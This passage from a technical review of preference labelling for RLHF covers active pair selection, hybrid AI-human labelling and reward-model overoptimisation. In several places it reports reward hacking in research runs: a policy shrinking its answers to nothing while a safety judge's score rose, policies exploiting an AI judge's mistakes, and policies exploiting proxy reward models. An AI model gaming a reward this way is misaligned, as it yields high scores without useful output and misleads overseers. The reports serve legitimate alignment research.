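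They also found that which labels work best depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of examples, then trained both resulting versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A developer who pays for labels selected for one model may therefore find them less useful for its successor.

### Collapse and computing time

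Oh and colleagues also measured how training changed accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect policies that scored well with the judge but lost general ability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver as judge, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random labels and rose by 0.1 with selected ones. With DeBERTa as judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random labels and 0.4 with selected ones.

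In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the average answer length fell from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while the win rate rose above 70%. The judge rated safety, and an empty answer contains nothing harmful, which may explain the higher win rate.

Selecting labels did not always prevent collapse. On instruction following with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected labels and gained 1.1 with random ones. With Skywork as judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than nine points with both selected and random labels. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapsed run can largely determine it. The Gemma-2B harmlessness results suggest that selection may stabilise some fragile models, but they do not show that it reliably prevents collapse.

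Selection also slowed training. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with selection, about 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds it took with random choice. Most of the extra time went to generating and scoring candidate answers.

The added cost is small when people do the labelling. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, less than the 22 cents estimated earlier for one human comparison of two summaries. Saving one human label per cycle would therefore cover it. The added cost matters more when a model supplies cheap labels, and it is wasted if selection does not improve the policy.

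### Picking pairs with a large quality gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on the same prompts. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families each answered every prompt. An ensemble of small networks estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two answers per prompt. A large language model then scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

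Two of the rules, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling (DTS), appeared in the earlier DeepMind study. InfoMax selects uncertain pairs, while DTS often selects two strong answers to compare.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that look for a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best answer under one plausible reward function and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty allows:

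$$(y,y') = \arg\max_{y\neq y'}\Big(\big[r(y)+c\,u(y)\big] - \big[r(y')-c\,u(y')\big]\Big)$$

Here *r* is the estimated reward, *u* its uncertainty, and *c* a constant that sets how much the uncertainty counts.

Suppose four answers have estimated rewards of 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and −1.0, with an uncertainty of 1.5 for the third and 0.5 for the others. With *c* = 1, DeltaUCB compares the first answer with the fourth. InfoMax compares the second with the third, whose reward is the least certain. DTS most often compares the first two, while DRTS usually pairs one of those two with the fourth.

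The team used each rule to build a dataset from the prompts of UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. On each dataset, they trained a policy with DPO and a separate, ordinary reward model, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gains over that starting model, which scored 0.506 on the policy benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Scores run from 0 to 1.

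| Selection rule | Answers the judge must score per prompt | Policy: mean gain on four benchmarks | Reward model: gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all answers | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

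Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, InfoMax and DTS produced worse policies than random choice, while DRTS and DeltaUCB produced much better ones.

More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers. But DRTS also did better on tests that do not depend on a judge's preferences. It gained 0.055 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 0.024 for random choice, and 0.050 on following instructions that a program can check, compared with 0.028. DeltaUCB improved mathematics scores too, but was no better than random choice at following checkable instructions.

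Training a reward model took more labels than training a policy with DPO. DPO produced a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by DTS. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the complete dataset collected without active selection.

These savings are in labels, not computing. The team generated and scored answers from all 30 models for every prompt in advance so that they could compare many rules.

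### Why a quality gap helps the policy

With DPO, the policy learns from the difference between two answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that this difference can improve the policy even when neither answer is better than what it already writes.

The first test of the idea used bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the average barely changed.

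The model had learned that more headings were better, but the pairs did not show how many were too many. Learning that more is better helps on a mathematics test, where more correct answers are always better, but it would not help a user who wanted three headings.

Geng and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a smaller one. These pairs needed no labels because the team assumed that the larger Qwen model's answer was better. GPT-4o chose that answer in 80.5% of pairs. Training raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model scored only 57.5. The original preference data for the same model, which relied on far stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, raised the average to 63.0.

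A proof for a simple classifier shows why weak examples can teach a stronger model. The classifier, or student, learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a worse teacher's. Let α₀ be the cosine similarity between the student's weights and the true weights, and α_c and α_r the same quantity for the better and worse teachers. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 E$$

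where *E* measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers and not on how good either one is. With similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the student is right 86% of the time and the teachers 70% and 63%, yet the left side is still positive, at 0.038. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so *E* is usually close to zero.

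A wider reward gap also makes labels more reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 45 of 100 labels would push the policy in the wrong direction for a pair with a gap of 0.2, compared with 5 for a gap of 3. Fisher information can also favour wide gaps. In a reward model with one feature of weight 1, a pair with a gap of 2.4 carries about 44 times as much information as a pair with a gap of 0.2, because the larger feature difference raises the information more than the more predictable label lowers it.

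Training a policy on comparisons between two strong answers can make it worse. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. The policy's performance rose with the average quality gap between the paired answers up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The two datasets that harmed the policy paired a 72-billion-parameter model with models of 32 and 14 billion parameters. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, and training made the policy less likely to produce either. The researchers suspect the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour.

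A reward model has to rank answers of similar quality as well as answers that clearly differ, so it benefits from more varied pairs. In the ActiveUltraFeedback comparison, the dataset that always labelled a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained on such data may learn to recognise the larger model's writing style instead of what makes an answer good.

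The results also depend on the training algorithm. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO, the fixed Qwen pairs did much worse than with DPO, and random choice did much better, though only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules and needed fewer pairs.

### Tests on human labels

All the gains described so far in these comparisons came from tests in which models or formulas supplied the labels. Two studies tested selection on recorded human judgements, and neither found that it beat random choice.

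Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested rules for selecting which comparisons to label, using the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one that a rule ranked highest, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, another used Thompson sampling, and a third picked the comparison on which an ensemble disagreed most. Over five runs, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

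To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so that they could compare the ensemble's uncertainty with its actual error. The correlation was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, so the uncertainty explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their new final layers and the labels they trained on, so their predictions could agree and still be wrong. Disagreement between separately pretrained models might be more useful, but training them would take far more compute. The fixed random networks in the DeepMind method keep predictions varied with less compute.

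The human labels were also noisy, and much noisier for some comparisons than for others, so the rule that picked comparisons with predictions closest to 50% may have used labels on pairs where people's preferences were evenly split.

This experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the number of labels needed. A reward model of the same size trained on all the labels had an accuracy of 61.8%, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. That margin is well above the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues gained from doubling their labels.

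*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tests a method called PreferenceEKF on simulated control tasks such as walking robots and a robotic hand. PreferenceEKF updates a reward model after each label and tracks the model's uncertainty in 200 directions instead of across all its parameters. Zhou and Biyik compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty, giving each method 60 queries chosen either at random or by expected information gain.

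With simulated labels, selecting queries rather than choosing them at random significantly improved three of the five methods, including ensembles. PreferenceEKF improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers selected queries by disagreement or entropy instead, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries.

With crowdsourced human labels, selection did not improve any of the five methods, and all five predicted the labels poorly. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, which the reward models could not represent. The result may therefore apply more to mixed groups of annotators than to a single consistent annotator.

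In this study, selection increased PreferenceEKF's running time by only about 22%, from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes. Selection therefore does not always cause a twentyfold slowdown, although the reward models here were tiny compared with a language model.

### Why the results conflict

Uncertain pairs seem to help more when the labels train a reward model than when they train the policy directly. In ActiveUltraFeedback, InfoMax produced a slightly better reward model than random choice, although the difference fell just short of the team's threshold. However, InfoMax tied for the worst policy. DPO applies each label directly to the policy, whereas a reward model can combine many labels and score unlabelled answers. This may be why the DeepMind method, which trains a reward model, achieved its tenfold saving with uncertain pairs.

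A selection rule also needs a varied pool. The 30 models in ActiveUltraFeedback ranged widely in ability, so DRTS and DeltaUCB could find large gaps in quality for most prompts. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, all the candidates for a prompt came from one policy and were probably closer in quality. Gleave and Irving could choose only from pairs that people had already compared. But the answers don't have to come from different models, since the DeepMind method selected from 16 answers by a single policy.

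Human disagreement weakens selection further when a selection rule wrongly counts it as uncertainty that more labels could reduce. This problem should affect pairs with a wide quality gap less, and people could probably judge those pairs faster. None of these studies tested this directly. The two experiments with human labels selected pairs for uncertainty or expected information, while the experiments on quality gaps used AI judges or no judge.

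Selecting pairs for a large predicted gap can also miss some of the reward model's errors. In the example of the tenant's email, a reward model that gives no weight to the note about Friday would give nearly the same score to the version that keeps it and the version that drops it. DRTS and DeltaUCB would then tend not to select the pair, and a rule based on disagreement would also miss it if every ensemble member gave the note no weight. Random selection would still send some of these pairs to labellers, so a developer could reserve part of the budget for random comparisons to look for such errors.

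## Experiments that let AI label the easy cases and people the hard ones

Active selection leaves most candidate pairs without a label. In a hybrid method, an AI model labels those pairs too, and people label only the ones it probably got wrong. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles reported that one hybrid method, RLTHF, matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% as many human labels. Before the experiment, they had reversed a fifth to a quarter of the original human labels because a reward model ranked those pairs the other way.

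### Training on AI labels alone

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels about harm. The model first revised its own answers to fit a short list of written principles, and trained on the revisions. It then wrote pairs of answers, an AI evaluator chose the one in each pair that better fit the principles, and a reward model trained on those choices. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the method already divided labeling between people and AI, though by subject rather than difficulty. One motive was speed, because the team could change its objective without collecting new human labels.

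Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels with human labels directly. They took existing pairs of Reddit summaries and chat replies, and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. A smaller PaLM 2 model then trained against each. Researchers call the version with AI labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Human evaluators judged the results:

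| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI labels on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

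Because people judged the final answers, this is better evidence about human preferences than a model's score would be. But the AI labels still depended on some human ones, because the team chose the AI labeller's prompt by checking its labels against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. The team also corrected for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They ran the labeller on every pair in both orders and averaged the two results. For example, if an answer gets a 70% preference when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its label is 55%.

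Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent gain from AI preference labels came from switching to a stronger teacher. They studied a common recipe in which a model imitates answers by GPT-3.5 and then trains on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But when GPT-4 wrote the answers to imitate, imitation alone did as well as the full recipe or better.

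That explanation fits the Google results less well. When Lee and colleagues used an AI labeller the same size as the policy on summaries, evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human labels, since people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

AI feedback has since spread beyond preference labels. Lambert describes its use in evaluation and in rubric-based rewards, where a model scores answers against written criteria. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a reasoning model gives the reward directly during training, sometimes with a reference answer. A policy can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. In the baseline run of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI judge's reward rose while the policy's answers became less accurate.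 Training models to debate each other reduced the problem.

### How RLTHF divides the labelling

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the AI's mistakes. For each pair, they take the reward gap between the answer that the current label prefers and the other answer. A negative gap means that the reward model disagrees with the label. The method works as follows:

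1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset, following a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The algorithm ranks the pairs from the largest reward gap to the smallest.
4. It finds two sharp bends in the resulting curve. Labels above the first bend, the elbow, are mostly right. Below the second, the knee, errors are common.
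5. It takes the gap at the elbow and changes its sign to get the reflection point. Below that point, it reverses the AI's labels without asking anyone.
6. People label pairs from the reflection point upwards until the round's budget runs out.
7. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

Suppose the elbow is at a gap of 2 and the knee is at −0.5. The reflection point is then −2, where the reward model assigns the AI's preferred answer a 12% chance of being better.

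| Reward gap | What happens to the AI label |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | It stays, and the next reward model trains on it |
| 2 to −0.5 | It stays, but the next reward model skips the pairs nearest the knee |
| −0.5 to −2 | People replace it, starting at −2, as far as the budget allows |
| Below −2 | The algorithm reverses it |

The back-off ratio sets how many pairs above the knee the next reward model skips. A high ratio removes more wrong labels but leaves less variety in the training pairs. The team used 60% in the first three rounds, when the AI labels contained the most errors, then lowered it in steps to 10%. Amplification repeats each human-labelled pair in the training data, normally four times, so that the AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. Without repetition, the reward model improved more slowly at first, and with eight copies it improved less later on, probably because it overfitted.

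The method runs on 40,250 pairs, a quarter of the 161,000 training pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF. In each of six rounds, people label 1,610 pairs, or 4% of that quarter. The total of 9,660 labels is 6% of the full dataset and 24% of the quarter. Each human-labeled pair appears four times in the training data, so human labels make up at least 56% of what the last reward model trains on. After the last round, that reward model labels the whole dataset, and the policy trains on the result with DPO.

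The ranking works because a reward model cannot fit every label. It learns the patterns behind most of them, and labels that break those patterns end up near the bottom. But if the AI makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns that pattern too. If GPT-4o always picks the tenant's smoother email over the one that keeps the note about Friday, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the pair will rank near the top, where nobody checks it.

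As a safeguard in this method, people check some of the top-ranked pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. For a quarter of HH-RLHF, that is at most about 40 pairs. If 2% of the top-ranked pairs had an error, there would be roughly a 45% chance that a sample of 40 included none of them.

### What the targeted labels added

Preference accuracy on HH-RLHF started at 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels and rose to 89.6% after adding 6% of the human labels. On TL;DR, the Reddit summaries for which Stiennon and colleagues had collected labels, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. New reward models trained on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

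The main baseline used the same number of human labels as RLTHF, but on randomly chosen pairs, and kept GPT-4o's labels for the rest. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose about 16 times as much with RLTHF as with this baseline, which implies that the random labels added about one point. On TL;DR, it rose about five times as much.

The random baseline differs from RLTHF in more than the choice of pairs. Xu and colleagues describe it as simply mixing human labels into AI labels. An ablation shows how much the rest of the method matters, and the table gives preference accuracy after five rounds with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the AI labeller.

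| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The targeted labels added less than one point without amplification (repeating the human labels) and back-off (dropping doubtful AI labels). These steps were essential, but they might also have helped with randomly chosen labels. The paper does not report that comparison, so the 16-fold ratio cannot be credited to targeting alone.

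Collecting the human labels for RLTHF over several rounds, rather than all at once, raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, and the researchers recommend splitting the labeling budget into about two batches. With so few batches, RLTHF is much easier to run with real annotators than a method that updates after every 64 labels.

The team then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels and measured its win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to 4,000 prompts per dataset.

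| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Full human baseline | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone. RLTHF clearly beat GPT-4o's labels on both datasets, but its leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the full human baseline are less certain. On summaries, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of that baseline, which left little room for human labels to improve the results.

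### The reference labels

When the method called for a human label, the experiments took one from an existing dataset instead of asking a person. Xu and colleagues had already altered these datasets. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed each label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the ground truth in every experiment, including the full human baseline.

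The researchers give three reasons for correcting the labels. Earlier work had found many wrong labels in both datasets and had corrected them in a similar way. Wrong labels are also concentrated among the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so they would do unusual damage and carry over from one round to the next. Finally, the researchers argue that in real use, annotators with far fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes.

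They also tested the change by training policies on the original and altered labels. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on the altered labels won 55.7% of the time against the starting model, and the one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. Based on the AI judge's ratings, reversing the labels seems to have corrected more errors than it introduced, at least on HH-RLHF.

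The test does not show that the altered labels match what people wanted. A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns the majority's taste, so reversing the labels it disagrees with also removes sincere minority preferences. If most annotators make the same mistake, reversal can change the correct labels to match it. In the tenant example, reversal would change the labels of the 41% of hurried annotators who chose the email with the note about Friday.

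The alteration also makes high accuracy easier to reach. One of Bai and colleagues' reward models scored at most 74% on unaltered comparisons of this kind. After one reward model has replaced the labels it cannot predict, another can match 90% of the resulting labels.

The 6% to 7% figures therefore measure agreement with cleaned labels, which took every human label in the dataset to make. A developer with an unlabelled dataset could not clean labels this way, and people asked to label 9,660 difficult pairs would make some mistakes. The developer could ask three people about each difficult pair and take the majority answer, which would still need only 18% as many labels as the full dataset. The results do not show how well RLTHF would do with labels collected that way.

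### People who check answers with tools

The makers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models, did pay people to label difficult pairs carefully. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after curation. In the first stage, people verified a "gold" set of labels, and a reward model trained on a separate "silver" set that language models had labelled. The algorithm then looked for more pairs like the gold ones that the reward model found difficult. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability *p*, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

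$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each pair that the reward model got wrong led to eight new pairs, and each pair that it got right with 90% confidence led to one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using prompts that included similar examples labelled by people. After eight rounds, a second stage automatically filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs.

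People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset. The true number may be much lower, because the team also reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost 10 to 70 cents.

The most useful experiment had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol for checking facts and code. Labelling conditions mattered as much as who did the labelling, which fits Xing's argument that more labels cannot make up for details annotators overlook.

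The team also compared other ways of labelling with the gold labels:

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people who used AI tools, so the comparison probably favours methods that involve AI. Even so, it suggests that the pairs that are hard for an AI are not always the ones people judge most accurately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) starts from a similar premise. Its router sends questions to an AI by default, because the AI outperforms lay raters on most of the benchmark, and sends people only a small set on which they clearly do better.

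Over the eight rounds, filtering by language models and a reward model alone brought the average benchmark score to 74.2. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0, and adding back rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, reversing the rejected labels barely raised the score.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people check a sample of the reversed labels, which RLTHF did not do for the labels it altered. People agreed with 92% of the reversals when the decisions came from a reward model trained on gold labels together with the best reward model from the first stage. They agreed with only 57% to 61% when the decisions came from two of the team's older reward models. Whether it is safe to overrule human labels automatically therefore depends heavily on the reward model. The reward model used to alter HH-RLHF was trained on unverified crowdworker labels,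 so some of its reversals may well have been wrong.

Policies trained against the new reward models also scored higher on chat benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average over four benchmarks was 40.9, compared with 34.4 when training used the better of two earlier Skywork reward models. No fully human-labelled version of the 26 million pairs exists, so the results do not show what fraction of full RLHF's labels would be enough. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The team acknowledges that its protocol may miss minority preferences.

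### Correcting for biased AI labels

RLTHF looks for mistakes one pair at a time. A developer can also estimate how AI labels distort training on average, and subtract the distortion. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO, using *N* pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of *n* pairs with both AI and human labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

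Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair, ẑ is the AI label and *z* is the human label. The second sum measures how much the loss changes when the AI's labels replace the human ones. The weight *w* adjusts for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of answers.

The part of the error bound that depends on human labels is proportional to √(ν/*n*), where ν is the share of pairs on which the AI and people disagree and *n* is the number of human labels. The correction therefore needs fewer human labels when the AI agrees with people more often. With 25% disagreement, 1,000 human labels reduce this part of the bound as much as 4,000 would without AI labels.

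Xia and colleagues report that simply mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the bias. Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

In one experiment, a small model learned to continue film reviews positively. The team reversed 40% of the preference labels at random, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels. The model trained with ordinary DPO on the mixture of correct and reversed labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected version beat it 93.3% of the time, and a model trained with DPO on entirely correct labels did so 96.1% of the time.

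Randomly reversed labels are an easier problem than biased ones. If 80% of people prefer an answer, reversing 40% of labels at random still leaves it ahead with 56%, so enough labels would reveal the right ranking. AI judges are known to favour longer answers and answers by models similar to themselves, and this bias can put the worse answer ahead.

The correction also needs human-labelled pairs that are representative of the rest. RLTHF picks pairs that the AI probably got wrong, so using only those would overstate how often the AI is wrong. The random comparisons suggested earlier for finding a reward model's blind spots would also work here.

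The effect of label errors also depends on the training algorithm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations and uses it to spread a few labels across a dataset. On HH-RLHF, four annotators compared policies trained on the classifier's labels with policies trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the classifier started from. They preferred the policies trained on the classifier's labels when the algorithm was IPO, and those trained on the original labels when it was DPO, which the paper finds more sensitive to label errors. Each comparison used only 250 pairs of answers.

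### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

An AI labeller may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly. If developers choose human labels only to improve average accuracy, the people whose preferences the AI predicts badly can remain poorly served. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing both which pairs need a human label and whose label to get.

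The rule starts from the expected error of the AI label. If the AI labeller gives the first answer a probability *p*, and three stronger models give it an average probability μ, the score is

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

When the labeller gives 0.9 and the stronger models also average 0.9, the score is 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when both are 0.5, and to 0.57 when the labeller gives 0.9 but the stronger models average 0.3. The rule prioritises labels that are confident but probably wrong, which a rule based on the labeller's own uncertainty would skip. It then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels currently match poorly, and to any group the developer chooses to favour. In one setting, doubling the weight of a tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the human labels.

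Full human labelling predicted preferences better than AI labels alone, and the rule recovered 75% to 86% of that improvement with human labels on 20% of the pairs. A rule based on the labeller's uncertainty, with the same weights, recovered 40% to 49%. The "people" were written profiles with synthetic preferences, so the figures measure how well the method recovers a simulated population's choices.

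Ding and colleagues also asked 13 raters to rank answers from four policies by how well they suited a given profile, without knowing which policy had written them. Over 96 cases, the policy trained with 20% of the labels had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.31 for the policy trained with all the labels and 2.75 for random selection. But raters put the policy trained with all the labels first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27%.

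## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned reward

Active selection and hybrid labelling aim to produce an accurate reward model from fewer human labels. But policy training pushes the model toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, and these can be quite unlike any that people have compared.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it far too highly. Such answers appear in about 0.2% of held-out pairs, so they can lower preference accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer samples 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer has a 63% chance of having the flaw. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common. Overoptimisation occurs when the overrated answers replace good ones. Oh and colleagues saw an extreme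 case in which a policy's win rate rose while its answers shrank to nothing.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. On up to 90,000 of these labels, they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

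They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two formulas describe the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

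Here *R* is the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

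With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling peaks at one standard deviation when *d* = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would reduce the gain to 0.66 standard deviations, even though the chosen answers would have higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

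Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}] = \frac{V_g}{V_g+V_n}\times\text{proxy}$$

where *V_g* is the variance of the gold score and *V_n* the variance of the noise. With equal variances, half of every proxy point is real. The policy gets less than the proxy promises, but its quality never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers that lie outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep writing more after the extra length has stopped helping.

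Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy, so it worked like stopping training early, though this result may be sensitive to training settings. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the effect.

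### What more labels change

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, more labels led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and larger proxies did not need many fewer labels to pass this threshold. They also discarded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, because the accuracy of both was near chance even with the full dataset.

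Four passes over the same labels left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many labels raised it substantially.

The researchers found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain instead. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain Δ satisfies

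$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

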